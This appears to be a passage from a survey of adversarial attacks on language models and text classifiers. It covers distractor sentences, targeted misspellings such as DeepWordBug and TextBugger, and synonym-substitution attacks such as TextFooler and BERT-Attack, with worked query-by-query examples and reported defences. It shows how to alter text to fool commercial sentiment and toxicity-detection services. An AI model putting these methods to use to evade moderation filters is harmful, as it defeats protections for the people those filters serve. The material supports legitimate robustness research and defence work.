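|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| o1 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| R1 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

Two responses to the same prompt also differ in length, so some of these cases would occur without any trigger. Comparing two responses to the unaltered problem would make the figures easier to interpret.

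All four models date from late 2024 or early 2025. A later version of the paper, presented at the COLM conference in 2025, tests more models on 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by the AI software company Weights & Biases, some models became up to 700% more likely to err, and the triggers also worked on the instruction-following models Mistral and Phi-4. Collinear AI, one of the groups involved, released code, *CatAttack*, that runs each trigger six times on the 1,000 problems. Since models now make few mistakes on GSM8K, a large percentage increase may still mean few extra errors. For example, a 700% increase would raise a model's error rate from 0.5% to 4%.

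### Red herrings in an economics exam

CatAttack searches for sentences that harm model performance, whereas Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, measured the effect of irrelevant text that is the same for every model and not tuned to any of them. The test has 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem with a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but is not needed for the solution. The problems have a median length of 226 words, and the red herrings add a median of 37.

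Akimitsu gave both versions to 38 models, with and without a request for an explanation. This two-by-two design shows whether asking a model to explain its steps helps it ignore the passage. Each model answered all 240 prompts five times, which produced 45,402 scored responses.

| | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
|---|---|---|
| Without red herring | 55.2% | 62.2% |
| With red herring | 43.6% | 49.1% |

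To separate the two effects, Akimitsu fitted the equation

P(correct) = β₁d + β₂e + β₃de + model effect + problem effect,

where d is 1 if the red herring is present and e is 1 if the prompt asks for an explanation. The model and problem effects absorb differences in ability and difficulty. Without the interaction term β₃, the estimate of β₁ is −0.123, a loss of 12.3 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points, but β₃ was indistinguishable from zero, so explanations helped about as much with the red herring as without it.

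The red herrings made 37 of the 38 models less accurate. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, which is well within chance. The worst-affected model lost 27.3 points. Akimitsu also sorted the models by whether they reason before answering.

| Type of model | Models | Without red herring | With red herring | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
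| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

The differences between the three losses are not statistically significant, and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning does not protect models. This holds when the losses are measured in percentage points. But the models that reason by default lost 17% of the answers they would otherwise have got right, while those with no reasoning mode lost 31%, so the conclusion depends partly on the scale. The groups also contain different models, which may differ in size, age and training as well as in whether they reason.

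The wrong answers were hard to recognise as wrong. In the responses where Akimitsu asked for explanations, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share whose answer followed from the reasoning shown barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%.

The red herrings also appeared to do less harm on harder problems, but this result is less secure. Akimitsu had the models rate the problems' difficulty, and the red herrings lowered accuracy by 17.6 points in the group rated easiest but only 6.1 in the group rated hardest. However, 42.3% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest group had produced no correct answer even without the red herring, compared with 14.2% in the easiest, and a red herring could not lower accuracy on those pairs. When Akimitsu left them out, the trend shrank by about a quarter and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

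The main result depends on the passages being irrelevant. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data and shares them on request, so readers cannot check this from the published material alone. The check matters because 40% of CatAttack's modified problems had changed meaning, although a language model wrote those additions.

Of the studies here, only Akimitsu's includes reasoning models from 2026. Its 38 models range from Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, to newer ones such as Qwen3.7 Max.

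### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Gema and colleagues built questions on which more reasoning sometimes made models do worse, even though it might give them time to notice that a passage is irrelevant. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five distractors, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In one set of 2,500 questions the distractors are statements about probabilities, and in another they are snippets of Python code.

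The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, the model was asked for a small or large amount of reasoning. In the natural version, the model decided how much to reason, and five sampled responses to each question were ranked from shortest to longest. The controlled version is better evidence of cause and effect, since a model in the natural version may write more because it is already confused.

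Claude Opus 4 got worse in both. With the probability statements, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, and with Python code it fell to about 80% in the controlled version. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest natural responses to questions with five probability statements. But it didn't fall like this in the controlled version, so the extra length was probably a result of R1's confusion, not the cause. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and with Python code in the controlled version it improved as o3 reasoned longer.

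Gema and colleagues saw models reach the simple answer in their written reasoning and then return to the distractors, apparently trying to use every piece of information in the prompt. This habit is sensible for most exam questions, where the numbers are needed for the answer. The study tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all current in the first half of 2025.

Irrelevant text does not always lengthen a model's reasoning. Akimitsu found that the red herrings lowered accuracy without making the models use more resources, so a defence that flagged unusually long responses would miss many of these errors.

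### Does the distractor have to be on topic?

The size of the effect varies between studies, from zero for the sentence about cats on R1 to 12.3 points for Akimitsu's red herrings. One possible explanation is that distractors do more harm when they resemble the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested this with seven reasoning models from 2025 on eleven existing tests. They added a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", a distractor that a language model wrote for the particular question. They filtered out distractors that might help with the answer.

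Their headline figure, a fall of up to 80% in average score, is for the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It also depends on using the harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down. That model's score on a tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, while the ordinary average of its eleven scores fell by 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, the fall is 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the ordinary average.

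Lee and colleagues compared embeddings of each question and its distractor, then sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer. Longer distractors did not produce longer responses, which suggests that the distractors' content, not their length, caused the extra reasoning. But the most similar distractors were probably mostly hard negatives, so this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of being on topic from that of being written for the question.

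The separate tests give a less uniform picture. Averaging the scores of the seven models on five of them gives the following.

| Test | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions about several documents) | 77.0 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 37.3 |
| MultiHop-RAG (questions about several documents) | 74.5 | 66.7 | 67.8 | 40.4 |
| BBEH-Mini (varied reasoning puzzles) | 45.0 | 39.6 | 39.3 | 27.6 |
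| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 70.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 72.8 | 62.6 | 63.3 | 59.4 |

Resemblance matters most where the model has to find its answer in the documents it receives, as in SQuAD. It seems to matter little in science and competition maths. Hard negatives did slightly more damage than random text on AIME25, but only because of DeepSeek R1, which fell from 76.0 to 41.4. The other six models did about as badly with either. AIME25 has only 30 problems, so small differences there may be due to chance.

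Topical distractors therefore explain at most part of the variation. They could explain why the sentence about cats and the question about 175 affected R1 differently, but not why a random document lowered the models' AIME25 scores by ten points. Akimitsu's experiment does not settle this, because it did not test problems with off-topic passages of the same length.

The studies also start from very different error rates. CatAttack tripled R1's error rate, but from only 1.5% of problems, a rise of three points. Akimitsu's red herrings raised the error rate by about 12 points, but multiplied it by only 1.3 because the models already failed 41% of the problems. Part of the apparent disagreement depends on whether a reader measures the effect in points or as a ratio.

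### How an irrelevant sentence affects the answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied the internals of smaller models to see how irrelevant text harms their answers. Their running example is the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which the model should continue with "Berlin". They measured how a sentence placed before the prompt changes the logit of "Berlin", the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

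| Text placed before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The sentences about France and Munich are both on topic, but the first helps, presumably because it demonstrates the pattern of the answer, while the second hurts because it offers a competing answer. This suggests that a related distractor is dangerous when it contains something the model could mistake for the answer, which explains the results better than resemblance alone. AddSent's sentences and "around 175" are both distractors of this kind.

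The sentences about computers offer no rival capital, so their effect needs another explanation. Kukreja and colleagues traced part of it to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They gave each head h a score:

score(h) = average of [h's attention to the added text × the fall in h's support for the correct answer],

where any rise in support counts as zero. They call the heads with high scores intrusion heads. Without the irrelevant sentence, these heads attend to the question and to a marker at the start of the text. With it, part of their attention moves to the added words. They then promote words related to computers, and their support for "Berlin" weakens, mainly because they carry less from the question. The sentence about computers contributes little direct evidence against "Berlin".

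Blocking about ten of these heads (roughly 1% of the total) from reading the added text recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. This repair largely preserved the benefit of helpful text, such as the sentence that names Berlin. A broader repair to the middle layers restored 41–90% of the lost logit but also removed 45–87% of the benefit of helpful text. Both repairs require access to the model's internals, so its developer can use them but an outside user can't.

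The five models in this work, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Llama 3.1 8B (2024), do not reason before answering, and most of the analysis concerns a single next word. Whether the same heads matter over thousands of tokens of reasoning is an open question. The closest evidence is from Lee and colleagues, who tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on Gema and colleagues' questions with probability statements. Its attention to the distractors was much higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This correlation fits the account that distractors draw attention away from the question, but does not establish that this causes the errors.

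### Training against distractors

The simplest defence is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant statements. Weights & Biases reports that this lowered the error rate in the later CatAttack experiments but did not eliminate the problem. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a set of examples, made some models more robust, but triggers absent from the training data still caused errors. BiDAF had failed in much the same way after training on AddSent.

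Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training with strong distractors improved performance on problems like those in the training data and on other kinds of problems.

Lee and colleagues compared several methods on three open-weight models from 2025. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own solutions and receives a reward for a correct final answer. They also tried adding a second reward, RARE, for reasoning that copies or paraphrases the useful information in the prompt. The table gives the models' harmonic-mean scores on the eleven tests with hard negatives.

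| Method | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning made two of the three models worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. Reinforcement learning with RARE worked best on all three, but the largest model gained less than 3 points, and its score on AIME25 with hard negatives fell from 55.3 to 54.7. Lee and colleagues report that RARE also improves scores without distractors, so some of the gains in the table may reflect general improvement rather than greater resistance to distraction.

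## Misspellings: character edits against classifiers and translation systems

Misspelling attacks alter the original words, often by a single letter, whereas concatenation attacks leave them all in place. A misspelling can prevent a model from recognizing a word while a person barely notices the mistake.

How a misspelling fools a model depends on how the model turns letters into numbers. Older word-level models look up each word in a fixed dictionary and give every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding, so "wonderfl" is no closer to "wonderful" than "xqzt" is. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, count about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, while a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words, so a misspelling rarely produces another real word by accident.

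Newer models avoid unknown words by splitting text into subwords, common fragments that can spell out any word. But a typing error changes the split. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), one tokenizer (the program that does the splitting) keeps "doctor" whole but breaks "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". The model then has to recognise "doctor" from two fragments that rarely occur together. *TokSuite* reports that such errors tend to do more harm with tokenizers that keep words whole than with those that use smaller pieces.

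### DeepWordBug: score the words, then misspell them

Gao and colleagues' attack, DeepWordBug, first finds the words that matter most to the victim and then misspells them. It needs score access. Let F be the probability that the victim gives to its original label, and let x₁ … xₙ be the words of the text. Gao and colleagues propose four ways to score the word xᵢ:

- **Replace-1** = F(x₁ … xₙ) − F(the same text with xᵢ replaced by an unknown word)
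- **Temporal head** = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)
- **Temporal tail** = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ)
- **Combined** = temporal head + λ × temporal tail, where λ is a weight that the attacker chooses

The head score measures how much a word adds to the text before it. The score suits recurrent networks, which read in order, but ignores the text after the word. The tail score covers that text.

The attack then works down the ranking and changes each word by swapping two neighbouring letters, or by replacing, deleting or inserting one letter. It stops when the total edit distance reaches a limit ε. Edit distance is the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, so a swap counts as 2 and each of the other changes counts as 1.

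Suppose a classifier gives the review "A dull plot but superb acting" an 86% chance of being positive. The scores below use invented probabilities, a value of 0.50 for an empty text and λ = 1.

| Word | F up to this word | F from this word on | Head | Tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| dull | 0.20 | 0.86 | −0.30 | −0.07 | −0.37 |
| plot | 0.18 | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
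| but | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| superb | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.40 | **0.92** |
| acting | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.05 | **0.11** |

With ε = 2, the attacker can replace one letter of "superb" and delete one from "acting", which gives "A dull plot but suporb actng". A word-level victim processes both misspellings as unknown words, which leaves only "A dull plot but" intact, so it will probably classify the review as negative. Computing the scores took eleven queries.

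Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets with ε = 30. With the tail score, the attack removed an average of 68% of a word-level LSTM's accuracy. Misspelling randomly chosen words removed only 7%, so most of the damage comes from choosing the right words. A network that reads individual characters lost 49% of its accuracy under the replace-1 score, even though it doesn't look words up in a dictionary.

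A limit of 30 edits is generous. The news articles in one dataset average 41 words, so the attack could misspell about three-quarters of the words in a typical article. As published, it uses its whole allowance without checking whether the victim model has already misclassified the text. One altered email begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae", and any reader would notice the misspellings. Gao and colleagues believe that most readers would understand their examples, and report that many attacks succeed with only five edits, but they did not test human readers. Vijayaraghavan et al. (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, object that too many misspellings may irreversibly change the meaning.

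DeepWordBug was better at making ordinary email look like spam than at getting spam past the filter, because the classifier had learned to treat unknown words as a sign of spam. About 70% of the unknown words in the email dataset occur in spam.

### TextBugger against commercial services

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, designed a more economical attack for online services that charge for queries or limit their number. It begins by sending the victim each sentence separately, and concentrates on those that most strongly support the original label. Within them it ranks words by deleting each in turn. For each important word it tries five changes, or "bugs", and keeps the most damaging:

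- inserting a space
- deleting a letter
- swapping two letters
- replacing a letter with a lookalike or a neighbouring key
- replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning

It stops as soon as the label changes, and gives up if an automatic measure of similarity to the original falls to 0.8.

In one example, Amazon's sentiment service rated a film review 100% negative. The attack replaced the letter l in "terrible" with the digit 1, put a zero in "Unfortunately" and split "weak" into "wea k". The service then rated the review 89% positive.

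The next table compares success rates on film reviews for the first four services and on toxic comments for Perspective, Google's tool for detecting abuse. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case.

| Service | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
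| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |

The film reviews average 216 words, so the attack on Amazon's classifier changed fewer than three words in a typical review. Much of the attack's advantage over DeepWordBug probably comes from testing several changes to each word, whereas DeepWordBug picks its misspellings at random.

Li, Ji and colleagues also had people label the texts. These readers correctly labeled 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. When asked to mark anything suspicious, they found 30% of the planted errors and 38% of the mistakes that were already there. This is much better evidence of validity than Gao and colleagues offer, but a long review contains many other clues to its verdict, so readers could label it correctly without deciphering every altered word.

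### Typing errors in machine translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, added typing errors to transcripts of TED talks without querying the translation systems, so every system received the same kinds of noise. Some errors were synthetic, such as swapping two letters or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. For natural errors, they collected real mistakes from Wikipedia corrections and language learners' writing, and inserted them wherever a talk contained the correctly spelled word.

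They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one, which does not distinguish harmless differences from serious errors. The table gives the scores for German to English. All three systems were trained on clean text. The first two take characters as input, and Nematus takes subwords.

| System | Clean | Swapped letters | Keyboard errors | Fully scrambled words | Natural errors |
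|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 10.68 |

Natural errors look less harmful than keyboard errors here, but they affected only about 40% of the German words, whereas the keyboard errors affected every word. A German speaker easily translated a scrambled passage that all three systems failed to translate.

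Training on noisy text helped only with the kind of noise in the training data. A charCNN model trained on keyboard errors scored 33.28 on German with keyboard errors but 13.88 on German with natural errors, no better than before. Training on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard errors and natural errors raised the score on natural errors to 31.60 but lowered the score on clean text by about 3.5 points. In a sample of about 40 natural errors, a third reflected how the word sounds, which the synthetic noise did not imitate.

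A follow-up study, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), found synthetic noise more useful. Training on a mixture of synthetic errors recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to natural errors, but it made no significant difference on MTNT, a separate test of noisy text.

### Correcting the spelling first

One defence is to correct the spelling before the model reads the text. Gao and colleagues put an ordinary autocorrector in front of a news classifier that was 88% accurate on unaltered text. Their attack had reduced accuracy to 12–15%. The autocorrector restored it to 62–82% when each chosen word had one change, but to only 34% when the attack deleted two letters from each word. Microsoft's spelling checker cut TextBugger's success rate on film reviews from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon's classifier, but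 only from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective. It corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, which contain no spelling mistake.

Accepting the first suggestion from Google's spelling checker raised Google Translate's score on German text with natural errors from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text. For Czech, the same method lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the checker often had to choose among many possible word endings.

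Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a separate network to recognise misspelled words from their context. Their attack tries every permitted edit to the inner letters of longer words, and they ran it on the recogniser and the classifier together. This is a harder test than asking the recogniser to correct examples made for an undefended model. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

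| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser with a larger second recogniser as backup | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser that replaces unrecognised words with "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The last recogniser makes more mistakes than the one above it, with 10.6 wrong words per hundred compared with 6.9, yet it protects BERT slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by its lower sensitivity, the share of different misspellings that lead to different inputs for the classifier:

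sensitivity = average of (distinct inputs that reach the classifier ÷ misspellings tried).

If a hundred misspellings of "beautiful" all become "a", the attacker effectively has only one option. This also explains why subword models were more fragile than word-level ones in these tests. A word-level model treats almost every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, while a subword model may respond differently to each, so the attacker can look for the most damaging one. One edit lowered BERT's accuracy by 44 points and a word-level LSTM's by 21.

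Even without an attack, the defence of replacing unrecognised words with "a" reduced BERT's accuracy from 89% to 84% on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the recogniser altered some correctly spelled names.

### Large language models and random typos

Recent tests of large language models mostly use random errors, as Belinkov and Bisk did, and don't search for the most damaging ones. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words by changing one letter or swapping two. The table averages results from four tests covering reading, everyday physical knowledge, choosing how a passage continues, and school maths.

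| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Reasoning appears to make GPT-5.4 more vulnerable, although the results for OpenAI's models come from a subset of only 100 examples.

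Some of these losses occur because the edits could also alter numbers, which changes the correct answer. If "16 eggs" becomes "61 eggs", a model that calculates correctly with 61 is marked wrong. In a sample of maths problems that the open models had solved before the edits, the models failed 77% of those with an altered number and 33% of the rest. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of information that the model cannot recover, but many of these examples are invalid by Jia and Liang's standard.

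Tests that leave numbers unchanged tend to find smaller effects. In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), keyboard errors lowered the average score of five open models by 1.4 to 4.2 points, depending on the test, and swapped letters lowered it by 1.1 to 2.8. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues also left numbers unchanged and imitated how people type in 12 languages. Performance dropped by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. These realistic errors reduced performance less than arbitrary ones did, perhaps because the models' training text contains similar mistakes.

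But numbers don't account for all the disagreement. Keyboard errors lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 17 points on the test of physical knowledge, which seldom depends on a number. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), errors in 5% of words lowered GPT-4o mini's score on a test of general knowledge from 82.1% to 74.9%.

Other results also vary with the type of noise. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that six models lost 0.9 to 4.0 points on French text with heavy keyboard errors. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that typos and spacing changes hurt Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as they hurt open-weight models, but it counts only the most harmful change of each type. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tests models on maths problems altered by 13 transformations, most of which are unlike ordinary typing errors. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while some open models scored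 zero on the hardest ones.

All these figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because none of these tests targeted the words that most affected the model's output. DeepWordBug, which does, did about ten times as much damage to the word-level LSTM as random misspellings did.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to unusual subword splits, which draw the model's attention away from the useful parts of the prompt. Their comparison with harmless padding of the same length only weakly supports this. Llama-3.1-8B solved 66.2% of maths problems with padding, 64.2% with keyboard errors and 68.2% with swapped letters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) also found that instruction-tuned models cope well when correctly spelled text is split in unusual ways, so an unusual split alone is not enough to cause an error. Zhu and colleagues partly accept this, noting that errors typical of scanned text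 broke up words even more than swapped letters did but hardly affected accuracy.

Spelling correction is less dependable here than it was for BERT. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhu and colleagues found that a spelling checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on reading questions, but lowered accuracy further when letters were swapped. Asking the model to repair the text recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors in maths, but reduced accuracy on the reading questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage it needed for the answer.

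## Synonyms: word replacement against sentiment and inference classifiers

Synonym attacks replace words one at a time and try to preserve the meaning of each, for example by changing "charming" to "adorable". A spelling checker can undo many misspellings, but it finds nothing to correct in these replacements. The attacks usually target classifiers of sentiment or news topics, and models of natural language inference, which decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise).

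No attacker can try every combination of synonyms. If each word of a 20-word review has 50 possible replacements, the review has 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴. Word replacement is therefore a search problem, and the attacker has to decide which words to change, which replacements to allow, how to search the combinations and when to stop.

### TextFooler: the most important word first

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, now a baseline for later attacks. It needs access to the target model's output scores and works in five steps.

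1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and takes the fall in P(Y), the probability of the correct label Y, as that word's importance. If a deletion makes the victim switch to another label, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's probability. With only two labels, this doubles the score.
2. **Skip the function words.** Words such as "the" and "when" drop out of the ranking, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.
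3. **Collect candidates.** For the top-ranked word, TextFooler takes up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings, with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, since they occur in similar contexts, so TextFooler uses embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together.
4. **Filter them.** It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, and those that make the new sentence too dissimilar to the old one. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, supplies the similarity score.
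5. **Replace the word.** It tries the remaining candidates on the victim. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers P(Y) the most and moves to the next word.

The search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best option at each word and never reconsiders an earlier choice.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "The jokes are tired but the cast is charming" an 88% chance of being positive. The probabilities here are invented.

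| Word deleted | P(positive) | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| jokes | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| are | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| tired | 0.97 | −0.09 |
| but | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| the | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| cast | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| is | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| charming | 0.30 | 1.16 |

Deleting "charming" flips the label, so its score is twice the fall of 0.58. The attack skips the second-ranked word, "but", because it is a function word, so "cast" is next. The ranking takes ten queries, one for the full review and nine for the deletions.

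Four candidates for "charming" pass the filters: "delightful" (probability 0.84), "lovely" (0.82), "enchanting" (0.71) and "adorable" (0.58). None of them changes the label, so TextFooler keeps "adorable", which gives the lowest probability. For "cast" it tries "ensemble" (0.53), "troupe" (0.46) and "casting" (0.41). The last two make the review negative. "Casting" lowers the probability further, but "troupe" leaves the sentence closer to the original, so the attack ends with "The jokes are tired but the troupe is adorable". The attack takes 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 queries.

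Real attacks take more queries. TextFooler averaged 166 queries against BERT on film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words.

### TextFooler's results, and the trouble with inference

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions, it reduced accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0% by changing 18.5% of the words in the hypothesis. Older networks did worse. For example, a word-level LSTM's accuracy on the long reviews fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

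The ranking accounted for much of the attack's success. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy was still 68.3% on the short reviews and 59.2% on SNLI. The sentence-similarity filter affected the meaning of the altered text more than the attack's success. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy on the short reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%, but allowed replacements such as "diction" for "expressive", where the filtered attack had chosen "affective".

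Jin and colleagues list three kinds of error in their examples: the wrong sense of a word, as when "shows" becomes "testify"; bad grammar, as when "is biking" becomes "is motorcycle"; and changes of content that matter for the task. The third kind mostly affects inference. "A kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". Replacing "kid" with "girl" would seldom affect the verdict of a film review, but here it changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, so a victim model that changes its answer the same way is right.

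Two independent judges gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of a sample of about 100 film reviews and 85% of a sample of about 100 SNLI examples. Later studies, however, found that many synonym replacements change the meaning.

Retraining BERT with adversarial examples added to its training data slightly raised its accuracy under a new attack, from 11.5% to 18.7% on the short reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

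### A genetic search, and candidates from BERT itself

A greedy search can miss two replacements that work only in combination. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), published a year before TextFooler, deals with this by developing 60 altered versions of a text at once.

To make each version, the attack picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours, uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the context, and inserts the one that most raises the probability of the target wrong label. If the best of the 60 versions receives that label, the search ends. Otherwise, the best version is kept and 59 new ones replace the rest. Each new version takes every word at random from one of two parents, chosen with a preference for more successful versions, and then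 has one more word replaced. The search runs for up to 20 generations and can change at most 20% of the words in a review or 25% in a hypothesis.

The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews that an LSTM had first classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the same replacement step greedily, without a population, succeeded on only 52%. On SNLI, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time. Hypotheses there average nine words, so the 25% limit usually allows only two changes. Alzantot and colleagues also required the victim's label to change from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. In one success, replacing the single word "runner" with "racer" changed the label from entailment, at 86% confidence, to contradiction, at 43%. The version of the attack in the software library described in *TextAttack* (2020) accepts any wrong label, which is an easier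 goal.

The attack needs many queries because it maintains a population. With 60 versions and four candidate replacements for each, choosing the replacements alone can take 240 queries per generation.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept a greedy search like TextFooler's but took its candidates from BERT, a masked language model trained to guess missing words from their context. TextFooler's embeddings give "charming" the same neighbours in every sentence, whereas BERT can suggest words that suit the particular sentence. BERT-Attack leaves the word it wants to replace visible to BERT. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well suggest "dog". With "cat" visible, BERT's suggestions tend to stay closer to its meaning, and one pass through the model produces candidates for every position.

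The table compares the three attacks on versions of BERT fine-tuned for each task. Li, Ma and colleagues ran the genetic attack on only 50 of the long film reviews. For SNLI, the attacks changed only the hypothesis.

| Task and accuracy before attack | Attack | Accuracy left | Words changed | Queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, 95.6% | Genetic | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 | – |
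| | TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 | 0.74 |
| | BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 0.77 |
| Long film reviews, 90.9% | Genetic | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | – |
| | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.86 |
| | BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 0.86 |
| SNLI, 89.4% | Genetic | 14.7% | 20.8% | 613 | – |
| | TextFooler | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 | 0.45 |
| | BERT-Attack | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 | 0.40 |

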